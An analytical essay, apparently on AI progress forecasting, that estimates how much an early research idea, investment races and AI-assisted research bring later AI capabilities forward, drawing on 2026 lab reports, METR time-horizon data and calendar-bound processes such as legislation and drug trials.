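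The most relevant reply for the running example is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. An idea that cuts the compute for each training run by a third lets a company run one and a half times as many experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that these grow with the models. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, while algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck but a weaker one against a partial bottleneck, because many of the gains in those years came from ideas that help only at large scale, and total compute was growing throughout.

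Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies are also inconclusive because the answer depends on which of these measures of compute one uses. Forethought also relies on a judgement that a ceiling below ten is implausible, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. It cautiously concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

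Strong bottlenecks also weaken the feedback that preserves an early idea's lead. Suppose labour has already grown 900-fold and the example idea raises it by another 50%. The pace of research then rises by 22% at ρ = 0, by 8% at ρ = −0.2 and by 2% at ρ = −0.4. The effect would be larger if the idea also made experiments cheaper.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

AI companies began to publish figures on their use of AI in research in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the people worked. Hours of activity are weak evidence of progress, because an agent can run for a day and produce nothing useful.

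The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may be due to people learning what to delegate.

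AI agents' abilities also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run trained models.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. Such insights are much the same as the efficiency idea in the running example.

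Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the human working time they need and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

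The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR's staff estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

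The estimate is very uncertain. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for that gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The scores also cover well-specified tasks, where models may improve faster than they do at open-ended research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

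The acceleration is hard to see from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that those models could support the case for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. The internal models do make it much less likely, but outsiders know the least about them.

### Why faster tasks do not mean equally faster progress

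Doubling an AI agent's success rate doesn't double a researcher's output. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves 12% of the person's time on average. At 46% it saves 35%, which makes the person about one and a half times as fast at that kind of task.

Most of a researcher's week may consist of other things. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by

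1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time at all, and the other 74% had been no faster than before, Anthropic's research would have sped up only 1.35-fold. The company has met the problem in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint once Claude was producing so much code.

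People who use AI tools report the same gap between speed and value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Thomas Kwa of METR instead started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every standard economic model he tried implied that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled, provided the new code was as good as the old (Kwa, 2026).

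AI progress depends on compute as well as researchers' output, so raising output per researcher speeds up progress less than proportionally. Suppose that software and compute each contribute half of progress, and that labour and experimental compute matter equally for software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast, because the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour.

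Published estimates are spread around this figure. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or a gain of around 40x, an estimate Redwood Research considered far too high.

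On the same assumptions, METR's 1.7-fold acceleration would require researchers to work almost six times as fast, well above the speedup people reported in surveys. The difference may be because researchers' productivity rose sharply between spring and autumn, or because AI also saves compute by catching failed experiments early, which these calculations leave out. The benchmarks may also overstate the acceleration. OpenAI expected a gap like this in September, when it wrote that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for code and experiments. It named compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate as likely bottlenecks.

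### What forecasters concluded

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a model that first estimates how much effective compute an AI system needs to replace a company's human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, originally based that estimate on METR's time horizons. In August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, using an estimate of how quickly that gain doubles.

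METR's report then differed sharply from the model's forecast. The model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

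The forecasters reached that date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI systems' research judgement gives July or September 2027, Anthropic's automation figures give late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains give mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median fell to February 2027. That last figure deserves the least weight because it comes from rare runs of a model that had just failed for reasons the forecasters could not establish. The simpler extrapolations agree fairly well, but most rely on data from one company.

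Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on r. A single measurement of 1.7 shows that AI speeds up research, but it is consistent with an r below or above 1, because automating more tasks can raise the pace for a time even as returns to research worsen.

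Measuring the speed-up at two dates would give a better idea of how strongly the pace of progress depends on capability. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May. If the factor really rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the field made as much progress as it would have in about nine months at the old rate. If effective compute grew fiftyfold a year at the old rate, the exponent is about 0.12, the same as in the illustration with β = 0.6. If it grew tenfold, as Forethought assumes, the exponent is about 0.21.

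The example idea would then keep 5% to 8% of its advance, bringing later thresholds forward by four to seven days. Both the May and November figures are rough. The true feedback from capability alone is probably weaker than this estimate, because researchers also got better at using AI over those six months, and an early efficiency idea would not have sped that up.

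## How investors and rival laboratories respond to an early advance

An impressive early result attracts money, job applicants and rival companies, which bring later results sooner. An early advance can also speed up later ones through AI systems that do AI research.

ChatGPT is the usual example. Kevin Roose described its first two months in a New York Times column, reproduced in full in Tony's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023). The chatbot had gained more than 30 million users, and OpenAI had reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. Google had declared a "code red" and was rushing its own AI products to market. Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. People still disagree about how much of this would have happened anyway a few months later.

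### Two models of how investors respond

Karnofsky suggested two models when he discussed the timing of ChatGPT's release. In the elapsed-time model, the first striking demonstration creates as much excitement as there can be, and afterwards money and talent arrive as fast as people can organise themselves. Investment I then depends only on the time since the demonstration date t₀:

I(t) = f(t − t₀)

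Moving the demonstration forward by Δ moves all later investment forward by Δ.

In the level model, investment depends on V, the best capability that the public has seen so far:

I(t) = g(V(t))

An early release raises V only until the next model comes out. If the next model's release date doesn't change, investment returns that day to the path it would have followed without the early release.

Suppose the field invests $300 billion a year, and a company releases a chatbot in December instead of March. A better model is due in March either way.

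In the elapsed-time model, if investment grows by 70% a year from the first release, releasing the chatbot in December instead of March makes investment 14% higher on every date from March onwards. This adds about $56 billion in the first year and more in each later year. In the level model, if the chatbot raises investment to $340 billion a year, the earlier release adds $10 billion between December and March and nothing after that.

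The effects on later capabilities differ just as much. With the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, moving all investment forward by three months brings a distant capability threshold forward by 2.5 months if algorithmic progress keeps pace with investment, and by 1.1 months if it stays on its original schedule. The single $10 billion brings the threshold forward by a few days at most.

Karnofsky guessed that the truth lies somewhere between the two models, partly because revenue depends on both elapsed time and capability. For example, if elapsed time has weight w and capability has weight 1 − w, and either one alone would make investment grow at the same rate, a release that comes Δ early moves later investment forward by w × Δ. If w is one half and Δ is three months, that is six weeks.

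Spending data cannot determine w. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew steadily by about 70% a year. The jump fits the level model quite well. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that GPT-4 would probably have corrected them if ChatGPT had not. The steady growth since then fits either model, because capability has increased as time has passed.

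Two failures are evidence against the simplest elapsed-time model. Roose noted that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months before ChatGPT, and that Meta had withdrawn another AI project, Galactica, after three days. Neither started an investment boom, so a demonstration evidently has to be good enough, or easy enough to use, before the model can start counting time from it.

### The condition for pass-through above 1

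Karnofsky's three-month limit assumes that the early event only brings investment and other inputs forward. Write E(t) for research input without the early event and E′(t) for research input with it. Suppose that on every date

E′(t) ≤ E(t + Δ)

The field with the early event then never has more input than the other field has three months later, so the limit holds. Pass-through can exceed 1 only if the early event raises some input, before the threshold, above the level it would otherwise have reached three months later.

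This condition is hard to meet when inputs grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, compute grows 32% in three months, so an advance that comes three months early would have to raise compute more than 32% above its old path.

A race between companies is the most plausible way to get there. Suppose that each extra dollar one company spends leads its rivals to spend q dollars more, and that they keep responding to each other in the same way. An initial increase of x then grows to

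x ÷ (1 − q)

If q is one half, a 5% increase becomes 10%. It reaches 32% only if q is about 0.84, meaning that companies keep matching most of each other's extra spending.

Roose reported that OpenAI's executives ordered the release of ChatGPT in 2022 because some of them feared that another company would bring out a chatbot first. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot and had it ready in thirteen days. Google then reacted to OpenAI. These reactions mostly changed release dates, so they are weaker evidence that companies also matched each other's spending.

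The same account also supports the reply that a similar trigger was coming anyway. GPT-4 was nearly ready, and OpenAI already planned to release it in early 2023 along with several chatbots. It came out in March, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the executives were right about their rivals, a similar trigger might have come even sooner.

Christiano's critic doubted that any other company was close behind OpenAI. The critic said that Anthropic was the only other company working on capabilities that had set up training on human feedback, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano thought other methods would have worked nearly as well for a chatbot. He also objected that people give too many events a large share of the credit for the boom. If ChatGPT, GPT-3, the transformer and Microsoft's willingness to invest each get a large share, the credit adds up to far more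 than 100%.

He later conceded that this objection was too strong, because the variances of independent events add up, not their effects. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, since √100 × 10 = 100. So ChatGPT could have had a $10 billion effect and still left enough of the variation for everything else to explain.

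On balance, the evidence suggests that the race effect was real but mostly brought spending forward. Claims that it multiplied the advance, such as the estimate that Anthropic had already brought AI progress forward by three to five months, also need evidence of spending that would otherwise never have happened.

### From dollars to weeks

The model by Whitfill and colleagues offers a way to convert investment into time. In that model, capability in the long run depends only on the path of compute. If investment puts compute permanently a fraction x above its old path, and compute grows at rate g, the field gains

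ln(1 + x) ÷ g

In the exchange about ChatGPT, the critic's $10 billion was 2–5% of a total of $200–500 billion. With compute tripling every year, a lasting increase of that size brings each level of compute forward by 7 to 16 days. That is close to Christiano's guess of one to two weeks, though he did not derive it this way.

If the extra money lasts only one year, the chips it buys soon become a small share of a growing stock. The gain is 4 to 11 days at the end of that year, and about a third of that a year later.

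The critic's multiplier of three to five for ChatGPT's money rested on a rough guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up general AI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on building it. If a share a of all investment aims at general AI, a dollar of that kind is worth

1 ÷ (a + (1 − a) ÷ 10)

average dollars. A multiplier of three to five therefore implies that 11–26% of AI investment in 2023 aimed at general AI, which seems plausible.

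Another commenter thought the total was much too high, and guessed that the major companies had invested about $50 billion between them. Adding $10 billion to that would be a 20% increase.

| Assumption about the $10 billion | Increase in investment | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts for one year and counts as average money | 2–5% | 1.5–4 days, a year after it ends |
| Lasts and counts as average money | 2–5% | 1–2 weeks |
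| Lasts and counts three to five times as much | 6–25% | 3–11 weeks |
| Lasts, on a base of $50 billion | 20% | 9 weeks |

The last two rows are alternatives because a narrower base already leaves out much of the less relevant spending, and applying the multiplier as well would correct for it twice. The critic's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks also allowed for a transformed race.

All of these figures assume that the money would never have come otherwise. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how much money came earlier, and by how long. If ChatGPT brought a 5% increase forward by three months, the gain is about four days at the end of those three months and, a year later, little more than one day.

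The running example attracts even less extra investment. Investors see the idea only through the models it improves, and in the level model it puts visible capability 1.24 months ahead for three months. Investment is about 6% higher during those months, and a year later this has brought capability forward by roughly a day and a half. The elapsed-time model hardly applies, because the idea is another efficiency improvement rather than a first demonstration.

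The same $10 billion also buys less time in 2026. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, so $10 billion is about 1% of that and gains three days if it is sustained. The multiplier has probably fallen too. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used somewhat under half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If half of all investment now goes toward general AI, the formula gives a multiplier of just under two.

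### How much room is left in late 2026

In 2023, the big technology companies could respond to ChatGPT with money they already had. According to S&P Global (2026), companies in the S&P 500 held cash worth 3.3 times their yearly capital spending in 2021, and the ratio has fallen since.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that capital spending at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4 came out. The total was nearly $500 billion in 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. These companies now spend most of their operating profit on capital investment.

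Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026). Its free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion. It had been negative in the second quarter too, which Reuters called the company's first cash burn on record (*Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs*, 2026). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, though the company still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026).

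Further increases therefore depend on outside investors, and in October they were wary. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it reported its results, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Meta's fell 7% after it raised the lower end of its spending forecast for 2026 and declined to give one for 2027.

Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, a 50% increase. Bringing that growth forward by three months, as in the elapsed-time model, would take about $32 billion more in 2027. Alphabet raised more than that in a single quarter by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). So the company could probably still respond to an early advance, but it would have to persuade investors to fund the extra spending.

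Extra spending may buy less compute than it used to, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% by May. New data centres take years to build, so part of any extra spending will raise prices before it adds compute.

Investors may respond just as strongly to an early advance when finances are tight. S&P Global expects the investment cycle to turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Many projects may now be close to that point, and an impressive model could determine whether they go ahead. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. An early advance that changed those expectations could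 therefore still affect spending, especially if it came shortly before companies set their 2027 budgets.

Expectations can also fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their investment sharply if it fails to produce revenue. Existing contracts would limit the cuts, since Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). But if compute growth halved for a year, the field would lose about six months under the model by Whitfill and colleagues, far more than extra investment could gain in the running example.

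## What past jumps in AI progress show

Under the models so far, finding an idea three months early could bring a distant capability forward by between zero and three months. Data on past AI progress can help test these models, because each predicts a different pattern after a sudden jump.

### What each model predicts

Suppose a capability index rises by 6 points a year, and a new model scores 3 points above the trend line, which puts the field six months ahead. If the lead is temporary, the field returns to the old line, which shows up as six months without a new record because the best score so far can't fall. If the shift is permanent, scores keep rising at 6 points a year along a line 3 points higher. If progress speeds up, the gap from the old line keeps growing, even if there was no initial jump.

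| Pattern | Best score over the next six months | Lead over the old trend after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary bump | Flat | None | None |
| Permanent shift | Rises 3 points | 6 months | 6 months |
| Speedup to 12 points a year | Rises 6 points | 1 year | 3 years |

In Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4 comes closest to a temporary jump ahead of the trend. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, about six months ahead of the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted. The next record came almost a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5, by then about five months behind the line. However, the line starts with GPT-4, so there is no earlier trend to show that GPT-4 was ahead of schedule.

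A jump has to be fairly large to stand out. In June 2026, a record-setting model needed to score about 5 points above the trend to fall outside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, which is four months of progress at the recent pace. The idea in the running example puts the field 1.24 months ahead, or about 1.5 points, for only three months. New records came every seven or eight weeks on average, so the idea would raise one or two scores by less than the usual scatter, and nobody could see its effect in the index.

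A change in the rate of AI progress is easier to detect if it lasts. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling of that rate. With moderate noise, they could detect it from benchmark scores within two to three months when progress accelerated across all models. But their method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. For someone who thought a doubling was 20% likely, an alarm should raise that estimate to only about 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling.

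### The AI Impacts test

The AI Impacts researcher who questioned Christiano's argument about overhang in 2023 described a test of what happens after a large advance. The group compared two deliberately simple models. In the first, progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on the date. The quality of the technology seen at time t is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on

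G(t) = G₀ × e^(A × t)

where A is the growth rate. An unusually good system is then a lucky draw. It may change forecasters' estimates of the trend, but it has no effect on later systems. In the second model, there is no trend to return to. Each day brings a small chance of an advance of random size, and the advances accumulate, so a large one brings every later level closer.

The two models differ in what they predict about fractional progress, meaning the percentage by which each advance improves on the last. After a lucky draw, the first model predicts unusually small gains until the trend catches up, while the second predicts no change. The group saw no slowdown in fractional progress after large advances, which favours the second model and a permanent shift. (One sentence in the comment puts the result the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

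Besides the weaknesses in the data and statistics, the researcher warned that the group had chosen the two models mainly because many people seemed to believe something like them and because the models were easy to check. The researcher's own best guess was a third model, in which advances come from a limited pool and progress slows as the pool empties. The group didn't test this model, because progress in their data wasn't slowing.

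AI Impacts has published a much larger study of sudden jumps, but on a different question. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more progress than a century of the earlier trend would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 88 jumps that each equal at least ten years of earlier progress. It classes 39 of them as large, meaning more than 100 years, and the rest as moderate.

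These figures can't show how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for technologies that had them (AI Impacts, 2019). The study also measures how far a jump departed from the earlier trend, not whether the lead lasted. And its ten-year threshold is far too high to capture AI models that arrive a few months early.

### Reasoning models as a test case

The introduction of reasoning models in September 2024 is the best recent case. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted the next six months of data. On three measures (Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating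 curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the sharp break is not certain.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to show a change in the trend.

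The September 2026 version of the index can be used to roughly separate the initial shift from the speedup that followed. On 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the old trend line, which is nearly nine months of progress at the old rate of about 6 points a year. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year. By June 2026 it was 18 points above where the old line would have been, a lead of almost three years at the old rate. The initial jump accounts for about nine months of that lead, and the steeper slope for just over two years.

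The break took some time to become visible. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, within the old trend's 90% interval, which had an upper limit of 137.7. In December, the full o1 scored 142.7, well above the limit, which was by then 139.2. At that point, either a single jump or a steeper slope would have fitted the data.

Some developers released versions of a model with and without reasoning, and comparing them shows the jump more directly. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on the same base as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than four weeks later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher, about a year of progress at the old rate. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only about one point above the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash of December 2024. So reasoning training could produce a real jump, but its size depended heavily on how the developer did the training. These comparisons can't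 show whether reasoning training also made later progress faster.

The date of the break is less clear than this account suggests. Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to real scores and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also dated the break in its index to April 2024, but it found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

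The method may explain why the break falls as early as April. Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could bend but not jump, and such a line has to steepen early to fit a later jump. The two lines, extended backwards from September 2026, cross in early February 2024, although Epoch AI's new line describes only models from September onwards. The April break is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models.

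The choice of end date can matter as much. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025. Epoch AI's public index rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, which is about 40% faster. No model had beaten that record by mid-August, so ending the second period then lowers its rate to 14.4 points a year, only 12% faster than the first.

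### Changes in METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon gives a second view of the same period. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated it with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. The new tasks changed the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
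| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the two columns share their oldest data. Progress since 2023 looks about a quarter faster with the new tasks, mainly because GPT-4's estimate is lower on them and GPT-5's is higher. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent time horizons more than older ones, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the doubling time since 2023 is now about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

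That interval is narrow enough to show that time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend, but far too wide to show the speedups that Christiano and his critics discussed in 2023. A 3% speedup would shorten a doubling time of 129 days by less than four days.

Part of the 2024 acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best AI systems moved through most of this easier range just as reasoning models arrived. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude 3.7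 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025.

This can't explain all of the acceleration, because time horizons kept growing quickly after the easy stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the time horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. Even if the March correction took 20% off the later figure and nothing off the earlier one, the doubling time would be about 130 days.

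The human completion times behind the scale are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

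The tasks used to measure time horizons are now almost too easy for recent models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, progress from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 15 months. METR has warned since May 2026 on its live page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert also cites a METR review that rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

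METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse at tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The measures that show the clearest break in 2024 rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

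### Why the cause remains unclear

When developers introduced reasoning models, they also used more compute for each answer and much more for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, and guesses that companies could increase this about another 30-fold with the compute they already owned.

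If that increase caused the steeper slope, the speedup should fade once reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total compute. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, the time between the releases of o1 and o3, a 30-fold increase would have taken six months and ended in late 2025. At tenfold a year, it would have lasted until about October 2026. Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown before June 2026, which is evidence against the faster growth rate as the cause of the trend, but its data end too early to test the slower rate.

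*METR Time Horizons*-style exponential fits can hide such a change, because the long-run trend may consist of several shorter bursts.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes a related argument with a model that multiplies the quality of the base model by the gain from reasoning. If reasoning stops improving while base models continue at their old pace, progress slows again but capabilities keep the gains already made. The apparent speedup would then have been a large shift in the level of capabilities, spread over a few years. Exponential growth would continue only if new breakthroughs kept arriving.

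AI progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the huge jump that some had expected early on. ryan_greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

Even a perfect measurement of the speedup would not tell us the pass-through of an early idea. The trend shows what happened after reasoning models arrived and rivals reproduced them within months, but pass-through depends on what would have happened if reasoning models had arrived three months later. Epoch AI's trend in June 2026 would have been about 3.5 points lower if every later model had also slipped by three months, but unchanged if companies had caught up by using chips they already owned. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single new model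 extends 3 points below the trend, so even someone who could observe that other history would need several of its models to tell the two cases apart.

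## Which processes run on calendar time

If AI progress doubled in speed and everything else did too, the world would be as well prepared for each new capability as before. Companies would reach each capability in half the time, but lawmakers, courts and safety researchers would also work twice as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) makes this argument and considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. In practice, people and institutions would not speed up tenfold. The paper compares this to technology advancing at its old pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. For a doubling, the equivalent is about eight hours a day.

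How much preparation time is lost when an idea arrives early depends on which processes speed up along with AI progress. A calendar-time process is one that doesn't get shorter when AI progress speeds up. In many processes, only some steps run on calendar time.

| If AI progress doubles in speed, the process takes | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About half as long | Searching software for flaws, drafting and summarising documents, proving theorems that a computer can check | AI does nearly all the work |
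| Less time than before, but more than half | Passing a law, negotiating a treaty, writing a technical standard, deciding a court case, testing a drug, building a power plant or chip factory, training a researcher | AI can do some steps, but others wait for people, materials or biology |
| As long as before | Terms of office, legal notice periods, a year's follow-up of patients, watching a deployed AI system for problems that develop slowly | Law or nature sets the duration |

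Large training runs would roughly keep pace with faster progress, so they don't belong in the last row, even though they occupy the chips for months. Developers choose how long to train, and faster progress gives them a reason to stop sooner. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date and uses the hardware and methods available when it starts. If these improve at a rate g, a run of length L achieves effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ g. Doubling g halves the best length, so the nine-month limit that Epoch AI expects would fall to about four and a half months.

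### The limit on a partial speedup

Write s for the share of a task's original duration that nothing can shorten. (This is a different quantity from the s in the first section's formula.) If everything else becomes k times as fast, Amdahl's law gives

total speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

However large k becomes, the total speedup is at most 1/s.

A two-year task might have an s of one half. If AI progress doubles in speed and the other half of the task speeds up with it, the task takes 18 months. During that time, AI makes as much progress as it used to make in three years, so the task ends further behind AI even though it finishes sooner.

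Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows how little time speeding up a single step can save. The company settled on the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after publication, so designing it instantly would have saved only two of those days.

Testing included two waits that no computer could shorten. Volunteers received their doses 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. Together the waits took about 89 days, so s was 0.26 and the vaccine could have arrived at most 3.8 times as fast. The two months were partly a policy choice, since the regulator could have accepted less evidence.

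### Laws, standards and courts

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU published the final law in July 2024, and it will take full effect in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

The last delay came from the technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished. By then the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside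 regulated products by a year to August 2028. Drafting the law faster would not have removed this delay.

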